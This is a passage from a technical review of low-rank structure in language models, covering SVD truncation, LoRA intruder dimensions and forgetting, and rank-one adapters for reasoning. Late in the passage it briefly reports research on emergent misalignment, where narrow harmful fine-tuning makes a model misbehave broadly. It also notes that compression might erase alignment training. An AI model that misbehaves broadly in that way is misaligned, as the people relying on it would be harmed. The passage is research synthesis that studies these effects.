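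The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. Fine-tuning could compensate for the lost directions when the researchers removed them before it, but not when they removed them after. Their Pythia result also shows that small singular values can matter in a model that hasn't been fine-tuned. A simpler explanation is that the two groups measured different things. Sharma and colleagues truncated one matrix, chosen to improve answers to particular questions, while the Pythia experiment changed every layer and measured the prediction of ordinary text. On ordinary text, truncation hurt performance in both studies.

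### A small change that decides the next word

*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) offers an explanation of why weak directions can matter so much, at least in a model's last matrix. Suppose a model is given the text "She poured the milk into the" and assigns "cup" and "glass" a probability of 50% each. Raising the logit of "cup" by 0.1 and lowering that of "glass" by 0.1 changes the probabilities to 55% and 45%. The same change to the logits of two very unlikely tokens has almost no effect on the prediction, yet the total squared change in the logits is 0.02 in both cases.

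A singular value of the unembedding measures how far a direction moves the logits of the whole vocabulary, but nearly all tokens are implausible in any given context. A direction that separates "cup" from "glass" and does little else will have a small singular value. Activation weighting alone doesn't fix this, because it still counts every logit equally.

Xu tested ten models with up to 8 billion parameters, taking the 5% of directions with the smallest singular values in each and replacing the final hidden vector's component along them with its average. For comparison, Xu made random changes of the same length. The changes along the weak directions moved the logits less than the random changes, but on average they changed the predicted probabilities several times as much. The weak directions also contained far more than 5% of the difference between the two leading tokens.

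The weak directions changed the prediction more than random directions did in only 47–68% of texts, depending on the model, and a tenth of the texts accounted for most of the extra loss. An average over many texts would hide how much these directions matter in a few of them.

Xu also truncated the unembedding by 5%, 10% and 20% of its rank. Removing the smallest singular values increased the loss more than removing random directions, in every model and at every level. Removing the singular directions with the smallest expected effect on the prediction increased the loss less than random removal in all ten models at 10% and 20%. Activation-weighted truncation increased the loss even less in most models, even though it counts every logit equally. The experiments truncate only the unembedding, without retraining, so they don't show that weak directions in earlier layers work the same way. Later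 layers could amplify or cancel a small change made there.

### What survives compression

Keeping a matrix's strongest directions often works better than keeping random ones. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) tested this on a lens, a matrix trained to convert hidden vectors from a model's middle layers into vectors that the unembedding can decode. Truncating a GPT-2 small lens to rank 64 increased its error in predicting the model's output by 54%, while projecting it onto 64 random dimensions increased the error more than tenfold. But a lens trained at rank 64 from the start had an error within 7% of the full lens's. The task therefore needed few dimensions, but this wasn't clear from the full matrix's spectrum, because the best rank-64 approximation retained only 59% of the squared size of what training had added.

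Whole language models are harder to truncate. *AdaSVD* (2025) compared compression methods on four models with about 7 billion parameters. At 60% compression, two elaborate methods kept perplexity reasonable, but two simpler ones, which weight the SVD by activations or by estimated effect on the loss, failed. Low-rank compression also changes behavior that perplexity doesn't measure. *Decomposed Trust* (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025) found that it generally made models more robust to adversarial inputs, but less fair and worse at protecting personal information from a conversation. Their moral judgements also got worse, though examples in the prompt partly restored them. Staats and colleagues had warned that truncation might erase a model's alignment, the training that shapes how it should behave. These results don't show whether it does, partly because the compressed Llama model was a base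 version without such training.

Asante and colleagues traced changes in robustness to layers, a level too coarse to show whether individual features or circuits survive. *LowRankArena* (2026), a proposed standard evaluation for SVD compression, covers accuracy, speed and comparisons with pruning methods. Direct tests of features after SVD truncation are hard to find, and the closest evidence comes from other kinds of compression.

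In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) pruned GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B by setting half their weights to zero. Sparse autoencoders trained on the original models reconstructed the pruned models' activations about as well as those trained on the pruned models themselves. This suggests that much of the feature structure survived, but good overall reconstruction can hide damage to particular features. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026), which mainly studies quantisation (storing weights less precisely), therefore correlates each feature's activity before and after compression on the same text. Neither pruning nor quantisation removes whole singular directions, so features might fare differently under truncation.

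The closest evidence on circuits comes from Merullo and colleagues' test on GPT-2 small. Keeping only the strongest component of each inhibition head removed nearly all of the mover head's preference for the correct name. Truncating by singular value could therefore break a circuit even where a rank-one channel would preserve much of it.

Instead of truncating each matrix, Yan and colleagues approximate it by two sparse factors, in which most entries are zero. Each unit then reads from and writes to only a few coordinates. In tests on GPT-2 and Qwen models, their circuits typically needed fewer connections than circuits from other methods whose replacements were equally accurate. Exact dense factorisations, such as the full SVD, didn't give the same advantage. This follows partly from how the measure is defined, since a singular vector usually has nonzero entries in almost every coordinate.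 Having fewer connections also doesn't show that a circuit's units are meaningful, especially because the architecture gives the residual stream's coordinates no special significance.

For any input x, truncating W to rank k changes the layer's output by at most σₖ₊₁, the largest discarded singular value, times the length of x. The output therefore doesn't change if the discarded singular values are zero, and it barely changes if they are tiny and the inputs are never large. But Xu's results show that even a small change in output can alter a prediction, so researchers have to remove a weak direction and measure the effect on the model's behavior before calling it unimportant.

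## LoRA and full fine-tuning: new singular vectors in the tuned weights

Fine-tuning can give a weight matrix strong directions it didn't have before. Shuttleworth and colleagues looked for these directions by comparing each matrix's SVD before and after fine-tuning. They found far more after LoRA than after full fine-tuning, even when the two methods reached similar accuracy on the new task.

### Intruder dimensions

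Shuttleworth and colleagues call the new directions intruder dimensions. They find them in four steps:

1. Take the SVD of the original matrix W₀ and of the tuned matrix, which for LoRA is W₀ + (α/r)BA.
2. Select the k strongest write directions of the tuned matrix, where k is usually 10.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between each of these and every write direction of W₀.
4. Count a direction as an intruder if even its best match is below a threshold, usually 0.5.

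The third step uses all the write directions of W₀, including the weakest, so if fine-tuning only strengthens an existing weak direction, that direction has a close match and doesn't count as an intruder.

The researchers trained adapters of rank 1 to 64 on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, for six classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence and deciding whether two questions were duplicates. They also examined public versions of Llama 7B and Llama 2 7B that others had tuned on instructions, code or maths. In RoBERTa, adapters of rank 1 and 8 produced many intruders, adapters of rank 64 produced few or none, and full fine-tuning produced almost none. Llama 2 7B still had some intruders with adapters of rank 256.

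One exception is Llama 2 7B models tuned on code, where LoRA and full fine-tuning produced similar numbers of intruders when the researchers looked beyond the strongest directions. They attribute this to the large shift from ordinary text to code.

A high rank doesn't guarantee that an adapter spreads its changes over many directions. The results above are for adapters with the constant α set to twice the rank. When the researchers fixed α at 8 instead, adapters of every rank had intruders. At rank 768, the full width of RoBERTa's hidden vectors, LoRA can in principle make any change that full fine-tuning can. But the effective rank of its update was below 50 with α = 8 and above 100 with the larger α, compared with more than 400 for full fine-tuning.

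LoRA may produce intruders partly because it trains two matrices, A and B, and multiplies them, which tends to exaggerate the difference between strong and weak directions. Freezing A with equal singular values and training only B sharply reduced the number of strong intruders.

### New directions inside the old span

An intruder can lie within the span of the original singular vectors even though it resembles none of them. If the original matrix is square and has full rank, every intruder does, because the matrix's write directions span the whole output space. For example, the sum of 4,096 perpendicular unit vectors, scaled to length one, lies within their span, but its cosine with each of them is only 1/√4096 = 1/64, far below 0.5.

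Some later papers make this mistake. *The Fine-Tuning Trap* (2026) defines intruder dimensions as the subspace perpendicular to the pretrained weights. It also attributes them to full fine-tuning, the reverse of the original finding. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplicative Modulation for Adaptation*, describe them as "out-of-subspace singular vectors". They argue that a model loses earlier abilities when an update leaves the column space of the original matrix. Their method, GAIN, keeps the update within that space by multiplying each input channel of the matrix by a learned number.

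Xie and Alanwar (2026) object in *The Intruder Threshold* that this kind of argument can't distinguish LoRA from full fine-tuning. If the original columns already span the whole output space, neither method can leave it. Staying inside the space also doesn't rule out intruders. For example, multiplying one input channel by a huge number makes that channel's column the strongest write direction, and that column may be a mixture of many old write directions that doesn't closely resemble any of them.

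GAIN protected earlier abilities in the experiments. Yao and colleagues trained five models on eight kinds of text in turn. With a version of GAIN, average perplexity on the earlier kinds was 7–13% better than before any of this training, while with LoRA it was 18–36% worse. However, when basic GAIN was used on GPT-2 Large, the learned multipliers stayed between 0.94 and 1.06, so the method may work mainly by keeping changes small.

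*VeFA* (Wang, Gu and Huang, 2025) uses a different definition, in which the span does matter. It takes just enough of the strongest singular directions of W₀ to account for a chosen share of W₀'s squared size, and counts a tuned direction as an intruder if it lies almost entirely outside their span. The count therefore depends on the chosen share.

Wang and colleagues prefer this definition because reordering a network's hidden units can change cosine similarities without changing what the network computes. This matters little in practice, since fine-tuning starts from the original model and there is no reason for it to reorder the units. Their definition also has the same problem, because reordering the rows of the tuned matrix would usually change its column space.

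### Intruders and forgetting

Fine-tuning on a new task usually makes a model worse at predicting text like its original training data. Researchers call this forgetting and measure it as the rise in loss on such text. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that LoRA generally caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning, even when both had learned the new task equally well. Among the LoRA models, those with more intruder dimensions forgot more.

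The researchers trained rank-8 adapters on RoBERTa at several learning rates and checked them after each pass through the data. The Spearman rank correlation between the number of intruders and forgetting was 0.971 for RoBERTa and 0.59 for Llama 2 7B. The correlations with accuracy on the new task were −0.34 and −0.32, and neither was statistically significant. At high learning rates, LoRA models with many intruders forgot more than the fully fine-tuned model.

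Higher learning rates and longer training could increase both intruders and forgetting without one causing the other. The researchers therefore changed the intruders directly. In each matrix that had one, they took the strongest, with write direction u, read direction v and singular value σ, and changed the tuned matrix to

W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ,

where ΔW is the whole fine-tuning update. Setting λ = 1 changes nothing, and λ = 0 removes the intruder. The table gives some of the results as percentage changes from the unmodified tuned model.

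| Model and task | Rank | λ | Task accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, maths (MetaMath) | 256 | 0.3 | −0.1% | −33.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, maths (MetaMath) | 16 | 0.3 | −15.0% | −46.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, code (Magicoder) | 256 | 0.3 | −4.3% | −12.8% |
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions | 8 | 0.7 | 0.0% | −33.2% |
| RoBERTa, whether one sentence implies another | 1 | 0.1 | −18.7% | −13.3% |

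The first row is an unusually favourable case. Shrinking intruders that far often reduced accuracy, and the drop could be large in low-rank adapters. Shrinking them less was more reliable. At λ = 0.7, accuracy never fell by more than 2.7%, while forgetting fell by between 4% and 33%.

As a control, the researchers rescaled an original singular vector of similar strength in the RoBERTa models. Shrinking it increased forgetting and reduced accuracy more sharply. This rules out the possibility that shrinking any strong direction would help. But the control doesn't show that intruders are worse than the rest of the update, because the original vector was part of the model's earlier knowledge and the intruder came from fine-tuning. Shrinking other parts of the update by the same amount would be a better comparison.

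Intruders can also accumulate when a model is trained on several tasks in sequence. The researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning. With LoRA, they merged each adapter into the weights before starting the next task. To test the model on a task, they retrained only the final classifier. The two methods started out about equally accurate, but accuracy on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA at every rank, and fastest at the lowest ranks. Each LoRA task added intruders, while full fine-tuning mostly preserved the original singular vectors. The researchers conclude that keeping adapters for different tasks separate is safer than merging them one after another.

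*Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) argues instead that forgetting depends on the angles between the subspaces that different tasks use. When these subspaces were nearly perpendicular, changing the rank from 1 to 32 made almost no difference. The paper explains this by observing that LoRA's gradients had an effective rank near 1 whatever the adapter's rank. On real benchmarks, however, forgetting varied with rank, with a standard deviation of 10–19% of the mean. The two results may therefore conflict less than they seem to, since the RoBERTa tasks may not have used nearly perpendicular subspaces.

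### The strength at which an intruder appears

An adapter has no effect at the start of training, so intruders can appear only once it has grown. Shuttleworth and colleagues noted that adding a random direction should create an intruder if its strength exceeds the largest singular value of W₀. An intruder can also appear when the added direction is much weaker.

Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, worked out the exact point for large random matrices. Suppose a square matrix has p singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₚ. Add a rank-one update θuvᵀ, where u and v are random directions of length one and θ is the strength. Because u is random, it overlaps slightly with every old write direction, and v does the same with the old read directions. A new singular value z above σ₁ then has to satisfy, approximately,

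φ(z) = 1/θ, where φ(z) = (1/p) Σ z/(z² − σᵢ²).

The function φ is largest just above the old singular values and falls towards zero as z increases. For a weak update, 1/θ is larger than any value φ takes outside the old spectrum, so the equation has no solution there. The update is then spread across the existing singular vectors, and no new one stands out. Once θ is large enough, a solution appears above σ₁, and the top singular vector begins to point towards u.

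For a large square matrix of independent random numbers, scaled so that its largest singular value is 2, this happens at θ = 1. Above that strength, the new top singular value is θ + 1/θ, and the squared cosine between its write direction and u is 1 − 1/θ².

| Strength θ | Top singular value | Cosine of top write direction with u |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.75 |
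| 3 | 3.33 | 0.94 |

An update of strength 1.5 is weaker than the matrix's largest singular value, yet it produces a new top singular vector that mostly points along u. The simple condition would require a strength above 2.

Xie and Alanwar apply the same theory to trained weight matrices, using their measured singular values. For a matrix whose shorter side is c times its longer side, their formula for the critical scale s* is

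s* = θ̄ / (γσ₁(BA)), with θ̄ = 1/√D(z₀) and D(z) = φ(z)[cφ(z) + (1 − c)/z].

Here p is the length of the shorter side, γ is LoRA's scaling constant α/r, and σ₁(BA) is the largest singular value of the adapter product BA. The critical strength θ̄ depends only on the original matrix. Multiplying the trained adapter by s* would bring it to the threshold at which an intruder appears. For example, if θ̄ = 6, γ = 2 and σ₁(BA) = 2, then s* = 1.5, so the trained adapter is two-thirds of the way to the threshold. If s* is below 1, the formula predicts that the tuned matrix already has an intruder.

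The point z₀ must be slightly above σ₁, because φ becomes infinite at σ₁. Moving z₀ from 0.01% to 3% above σ₁ changed θ̄ by a median factor of 2.2–2.4 in five of the seven models tested and by 3.4–4.3 in the other two. The formula contains no numbers fitted to the adapters, but the choice of z₀ can change a prediction by as much as the margin of error the researchers allowed.

### Testing the threshold

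Xie and Alanwar trained 18 adapters of rank 16 or 256 on seven open models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They multiplied each adapter by 25 scales and recorded the smallest scale at which each weight matrix had an intruder. They ran 9,840 layer scans in total, where "layer" means a single weight matrix.

On average across the 18 adapters, the formula came within a factor of two of the measured threshold for 82.2% of matrices. Each adapter counts equally in this average, so the two OLMoE adapters, which account for nearly two-thirds of the scans, don't dominate it. The researchers compared the formula with two simpler predictions.

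| Prediction | Within a factor of two | Rank correlation with measured thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and Alanwar's formula | 82% | 0.66 |
| The adapter's median measured threshold, used for every matrix | 83% | None |
| The formula with the largest singular value of W₀ in place of θ̄ | 71% | 0.72 |

The median threshold did slightly better on the main measure, but it isn't a real prediction because finding it requires measuring the thresholds. It also can't identify which matrices are most at risk. The simple condition suggested by Shuttleworth and colleagues predicted the threshold's size less accurately but ranked the matrices better.

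The formula was more useful for finding matrices that had intruders at the adapter's trained strength, with a mean AUC of 0.89. AUC here is the chance that the formula ranks a random matrix with an intruder as more at risk than a random matrix without one, so guessing would score 0.5. The researchers don't report an AUC for the simple condition, so it is unclear how much of the result depends on the more elaborate theory.

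A variant of the formula performed much better. Some matrices have a few singular values far above the rest, which make the predicted threshold too high. Leaving them out makes the prediction too low. The geometric mean of the two predictions was within a factor of two of the actual threshold for 98% of matrices. Xie and Alanwar chose this combination after seeing the results on their own adapters, but it was also that close for 99.7% of the matrices in six adapters that other people had trained.

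Real intruders typically appeared at a strength 1.2 to 1.5 times lower than the original formula predicted. Accounting for the overlap between the adapter's strongest direction and the old singular vectors removed about half of the gap. Considering all the adapter's directions, since any of them could be the first to become an intruder, removed about half of what remained.

The same training recipe added intruders, or new leading singular vectors, to very different shares of the weight matrices depending on the model. With rank-256 adapters at the trained strength, the share of matrices with intruders was 0% in OLMo-2, 8–17% in Qwen and Llama, 45% in Mamba (which has no attention heads), and 91% in Mistral.

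Rank also had the opposite effect in Mistral from the one in RoBERTa, with the share of matrices with intruders rising from 49% at rank 8 to 91% at rank 256. Learning rates probably explain at least part of the difference. Shuttleworth and colleagues lowered the rate as they raised the rank in RoBERTa, so their rank-64 adapters trained at 1/64 of the rate used for rank 1. Xie and Alanwar kept the rate the same across ranks. When they halved it for the rank-256 Mistral adapter, the share fell from 91% to 27%.

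### Why full fine-tuning stays below the threshold

Xie and Alanwar built artificial updates of equal total size to find out which ones create intruders. An update concentrated in one random direction created an intruder in every matrix tested, at the predicted strength. An update aligned with the strongest old singular vectors never did. Aligning the update with a weaker old vector produced a new large singular value, but its direction was too similar to the old ones to count as an intruder. An update spread over 16 random directions had to be about three times as strong before the first intruder appeared.

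Full fine-tuning spreads its changes across far more directions than LoRA does, an estimated 385 in Qwen and 345 in Llama. With the part along the strongest old directions removed, the largest remaining component of each update was typically less than 1% of the critical strength, and no matrix crossed that threshold.

Spreading the update across many directions may not explain the whole gap. Dividing an update evenly among 385 directions makes its strongest component about 20 times weaker than if the whole update lay in one direction, but these components were 100–200 times below the threshold. The full fine-tuning updates may also have been smaller overall.

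### From thresholds to less forgetting

The thresholds also helped predict when models would start to forget. Xie and Alanwar gradually strengthened 16 adapters and recorded the strength at which perplexity on ordinary text reached 1.5 times its original value. This strength had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the adapter's median intruder threshold and was usually somewhat higher. For one Llama adapter, doubling the strength to the trained level raised perplexity only from 6.3 to 7.2, but doubling it twice more raised perplexity to over 15,000.

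The researchers then tested whether the location of an update mattered as well as its size. They strengthened either only the matrices predicted to be above their thresholds or only those predicted to be below, keeping the total size of the change equal. In Mistral, perplexity rose from 4.9 to 9,340 when they strengthened the above-threshold matrices, and to 39 when they strengthened the others. In Qwen and Llama, strengthening the above-threshold matrices caused only about 1.5 times as much damage. It did more damage in all three models, but the much larger difference in Mistral came from a model that had already collapsed.

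Xie and Alanwar also used the thresholds to set a separate limit on α for each matrix, so that the strongest part of the finished adapter would stay at or below 70% of θ̄. They needed an earlier training run to estimate how strong each adapter would become. For the rank-256 Mistral adapter, the limits reduced the perplexity increase from forgetting by 62%, from 4.71 to 1.77, without harming performance on the maths task.

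Using one lower value of α for the whole model, or halving the learning rate, is much simpler and worked about as well. Halving the learning rate reduced the rise in perplexity to 1.12 and gave 68.8% accuracy on school maths problems, compared with 64.6% under the original settings. The experiments don't show a clear benefit from setting a different limit for each matrix, so the useful result for training is the estimate of how strong an update a model can tolerate.

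Weakening the whole update also reduces forgetting, so some of the benefit of shrinking an intruder in the earlier rescaling experiment may come from undoing part of the fine-tuning.

### What the spectrum leaves unsaid

Comparing singular values and vectors before and after fine-tuning shows which matrices changed, how strongly, and whether their main directions are new, but not what the model learned. An intruder's read direction could respond to maths problems, a style of writing, or several unrelated things, and none of the tests above distinguishes between these possibilities.

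A new singular vector doesn't have to represent a new feature. *On the Simplicity-Similarity Tradeoff of LoRA and Full Fine-Tuning* reports that LoRA favours features that were already common in the model's original training data, while full fine-tuning favours simple features. This can be consistent with the finding that LoRA creates more new directions, because a vector can resemble no old singular vector and still be a mixture of them. A new vector could therefore combine familiar features in a new way.

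Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest that intruders are specific to the fine-tuning task. In RoBERTa, making the strongest ones 50% stronger left task accuracy about the same and increased forgetting of the model's earlier abilities. This result doesn't show what the intruders do. However, accuracy fell sharply when the researchers nearly removed the intruders from rank-1 adapters, which suggests that some of them contain part of what the model learned.

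The spectrum can also reflect how a model was trained. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training on example answers with training on rewards. The effective rank of LoRA updates consistently fell during reward-based training. In models that benefited from training on example answers, it grew as performance improved at intermediate learning rates. However, two adapters can have identical singular values and respond to entirely different inputs. To learn what an adapter does, researchers have to examine which inputs activate its read directions and how its write directions affect the model.

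## A rank-one adapter for reasoning

A rank-one adapter is the smallest possible and the easiest to examine in this way. For each token, it computes a single number, Ax, and adds that multiple of a fixed write direction to the output of the matrix it adapts. A researcher can record this number across many texts and read the passages where it is largest, knowing that nothing else passes through the adapter. Only the number's scale and sign are arbitrary, whereas at higher ranks the whole choice of bottleneck coordinates is arbitrary.

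Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, used rank-one adapters to study reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Full fine-tuning spreads the changes behind this behaviour over a huge number of weights. Ward and colleagues instead trained only a small adapter and measured how much of the improvement remained.

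### 448 numbers per token

The experiment used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters and 64 layers. The training data was 1,000 problems with worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, totaling about 10 million tokens. Each layer has four attention matrices and three MLP matrices, and each matrix got its own rank-one adapter. The resulting 64 × 7 = 448 adapters each produce one number per token. Together they have less than 0.03% as many trainable parameters as the model.

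The table compares the result with full fine-tuning. The number of problems solved is in brackets.

| Benchmark | Original model | Rank-one adapters | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 competition maths problems) | 23.3% (7) | 50.0% (15) | 60.0% (18) | 73% |
| MATH500 (500 maths problems) | 83.4% (417) | 91.0% (455) | 92.2% (461) | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (198 science questions) | 49.0% (97) | 58.1% (115) | 59.1% (117) | 90% |

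The adapters solved three fewer problems than full fine-tuning on AIME, six fewer on MATH500 and two fewer on GPQA-Diamond. Differences this small are hard to interpret. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reran nine models with different random seeds and found that scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 percentage points, with AIME 2024 among the least stable benchmarks. The 10-point AIME gap between the adapters and full fine-tuning could therefore be noise. The gains over the original model are more convincing, especially the 38 extra problems on MATH500.

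The share recovered also depends on how well the fully fine-tuned model scores. Simplescaling, which published the training problems, reports 56.7% on AIME 2024 and 95.4% on MATH500 for its own model trained on R1's solutions. Against those scores, the adapters would recover 80% of the gain on AIME but only 63% on MATH500, though the two groups may have tested their models differently.

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) warns that models may have seen some AIME 2024 problems in their original training, and that some reasoning results are specific to the Qwen family. A tiny adapter might do well on Qwen because it only has to bring out abilities the model already has. Nobody has shown that it would do as well on a model without those abilities.

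### What the numbers respond to

To interpret each adapter, Ward and colleagues collected the 64 training passages that activated it most strongly. They gave these to GPT-5 mini, which described the common pattern in at most ten words. In the same response, it rated the pattern as cleanly monosemantic, broad but consistent, or a mixture of unrelated things. For comparison, they repeated this for 60 neurons from each MLP in the original model.

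GPT-5 mini rated 22% of the adapters as cleanly monosemantic, about the same rate as for the neurons. One adapter responded to "Wait", a word that reasoning models often write before reconsidering a step. Another responded to single-letter variables and exponents, and a third to the numbers that mark positions in the names of molecules. Ward and colleagues picked these examples because they were interesting, so they aren't typical. Overall, the adapters responded to answers, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and phrases used in reasoning more often than the neurons did.

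Ward and colleagues consider the 22% a good result, since other researchers have found neurons useful for interpretability. But neurons are also the standard example of units that mix unrelated properties, so a rank of one clearly wasn't enough to prevent mixing. Masiak and colleagues argue that a rank of one makes mixing inevitable, because a single direction has to represent everything the adapter learns. This is too strong here, since what the adapter learns is spread across 448 directions, and some of them seem not to mix properties. Still, each matrix can contribute through only one direction.

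### Separating what single numbers mix

Several adapter activations can together identify a property that none of them identifies alone. Suppose there were only four adapters, and each of six properties activated a different pair of them. Hesitation might produce (1,1,0,0) and an equation (1,0,1,0). Each adapter would respond to three of the six properties, but the full pattern would show which property was present.

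As with features packed into a plane, this works only if few properties are active at once, because different combinations can produce the same pattern. For example, (1,1,1,1) could be hesitation plus the property with pattern (0,0,1,1), or an equation plus the property with pattern (0,1,0,1).

Ward and colleagues looked for such patterns by training a sparse autoencoder on all 448 numbers. It had 3,584 features and could use an average of 16 per token. The researchers discarded the features that never became active, which left about 2,000. Including every layer was important because one layer's adapters would have supplied only seven numbers.

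GPT-5 mini rated 62% of these features as cleanly monosemantic and another 22% as broad but consistent. One activated on "Hmm" in passages of hesitation, one on "is" in mathematical definitions, one on the formula for the volume of a sphere, and one on the word "closed" in topology.

The increase from 22% to 62% is large, but the rating method is lenient. GPT-5 mini judged each description against the same passages it had used to write that description, all of which strongly activated the feature. A harder test would use the description to predict how the feature responds to new text.

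High ratings don't show that a feature came from training, either. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. Feature descriptions often scored about as well for the random models as for the trained ones, particularly at larger sizes. The random models' features tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, which made them easy to describe.

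Some of the features Ward and colleagues show also centre on a single word, such as "closed". An SAE trained on 448 random read directions would be a useful control, because its score would indicate how much of the 62% is due to what the adapters learned.

Each SAE feature is a pattern across adapters and may combine numbers from early and late layers. Unlike an individual adapter, it therefore has no single write direction, and researchers can't work out what it does to the output just from knowing when it is active.

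### Which adapters the model needs

Ward and colleagues measured how much the model's predictions changed when they set a single adapter, or all the adapters in a layer, to zero. Layers 44, 45, 46 and 62 had the largest effects. MLP adapters mattered more than attention adapters. This was especially true of adapters on the gate matrix, which controls how strongly each MLP neuron responds.

They then removed all the adapters of one type and repeated the benchmarks. The scores below are percentages.

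| Benchmark | Original model | Attention adapters only | MLP adapters only | All adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 13.3 | 36.7 | 50.0 |
| MATH500 | 83.4 | 84.4 | 90.0 | 91.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 49.0 | 50.5 | 51.5 | 58.1 |

On MATH500, the MLP adapters alone kept 87% of the gain. On GPQA-Diamond, they kept 28% and the attention adapters alone kept 17%, a difference of only two questions. More than half of the gain on GPQA-Diamond therefore depended on having both. The two types had adapted to each other during training, so these results don't show what either could have achieved if trained alone.

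Removing an adapter can show that the model relies on it, but not that the adapter does what its description suggests. Ward and colleagues therefore tried steering, amplifying individual directions to see whether the output changed as expected. The results were inconclusive. The output changed noticeably only at more than 50 times the normal strength, when the model tended to write "Wait" and backtrack. One adapter out of 448 may do too little on its own, or changes this large may disrupt the model in much the same way whatever the direction represents.

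Changes in a rank-one adapter during training can be just as hard to interpret. Masiak and colleagues cite Turner and colleagues, who linked a rotation of the write direction to the start of emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful examples makes a model misbehave more broadly. Isayama and colleagues later found the same rotation with harmless training data.

A follow-up had more success in linking features to behaviour, using thousands of features per layer instead of one number per matrix. In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model with a version of it trained on R1's solutions. They approximated the difference between the two models' MLPs with 8,192 features per layer, only a few of which were active at a time. A language model classified only about 8% of a sample of these features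 as directly related to reasoning, and far more as related to general language or technical subjects.

The researchers then selected 5,623 features, about 2.4% of the total. Most of these promoted words such as "wait" and "hmm", and the rest responded to formatting at fixed positions in the prompt. Removing them cut the use of "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 times per 1,000 tokens and more than halved the length of responses. Accuracy stayed the same on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025.

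The researchers had chosen most of the features because they promote words like "wait", so the drop in that word is unsurprising. Adding the features to a model that almost never produced such words was more informative, because it raised the rate to 8.2. That model combined the reasoning model's attention layers with the original MLPs and had shown little sign of reasoning. The result is consistent with the MLP adapters' larger role in the rank-one experiment.

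### Training an adapter to remove an ability

By contrast, Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, trained rank-2 adapters to remove one ability at a time from Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. They took each adapter's weights as evidence of where the model stores that ability.

For each prompt x, the researchers supplied a correct answer y⁺ and a wrong answer y⁻. Training reduced

log p(y⁺|x) − log p(y⁻|x),

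where p is the model's probability for an answer. If the prompt asks for the French for "hello", for example, training makes "bonjour" less likely relative to "adios". To limit other damage, the training objective also penalises the size of the adapter's output on ordinary text, and two further penalties keep its weights small and sparse.

In the main experiment, accuracy fell by 20 to 43 percentage points on five tasks. Perplexity on ordinary text stayed close to its original 11.1, and average accuracy on a set of 24 tasks, originally 50%, stayed at or above 47%. Eight comparison methods usually had a smaller effect and did more damage to other abilities. But several of them were designed only to locate important components, and Fu and colleagues turned them into edits by adding noise to those components. The adapter had an obvious advantage over these methods because it was trained to preserve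 performance on ordinary text.

Fu and colleagues argue that abilities occupy low-dimensional subspaces, partly because raising the rank didn't improve removal. The table gives the change in accuracy on the target task, in percentage points.

| Ability | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 4 | Rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | −20 | −20 | −13 | −15 |
| Common sense | −3 | −21 | −3 | −3 |
| Indirect objects | −28 | −43 | −25 | −25 |
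| Moral judgement | −44 | −28 | −31 | −28 |
| Analogies | −34 | −20 | −27 | −20 |

These results don't support a claim about dimension. A rank-4 adapter can make any change that a rank-2 adapter can, so if it removes less, the cause must lie in training. For example, if α stayed the same at every rank, the factor α/r would have made the higher-rank adapters weaker at the start. The test sets also had only about 20 to 40 examples per task, so one answer changes a score by 2.5 to 5 percentage points. Rank 2 also means two directions in each adapted matrix, so the change to the whole model has many more.

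It is also unclear whether training removed the abilities. In the main experiment, accuracy meant giving the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one. A model that couldn't distinguish the two would score about 50% on this measure, but in a wider test of 24 abilities, accuracy on arithmetic fell from 100% to 0%. If that test used the same measure, the model gave the wrong answer a higher probability every time, which means it could still distinguish them. Training could produce this result because the loss keeps falling after the two probabilities become equal. On some indirect-object prompts, the edited model did give the wrong name a higher probability.

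Some abilities were also hard to separate from the rest of the model. Training against "language generation" reduced accuracy only from 100% to 78% but raised perplexity on ordinary text from 11.1 to 50.6.

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the subspace they find may be neither unique nor minimal. For instance, an adapter could recognise translation prompts and suppress the right word near the output while leaving the model's knowledge of French intact. This weakens their conclusions about where abilities are located, such as the claim that basic language tasks depend on earlier layers and creative tasks on later ones. They infer this from the size of BA in each layer, which shows where training made large changes, but the ability could be elsewhere.

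They also report that adapters for related tasks have similar weights. But they compared the raw entries of A and B, which can differ between adapters that make exactly the same change.

### When the effect has a higher rank than the adapter

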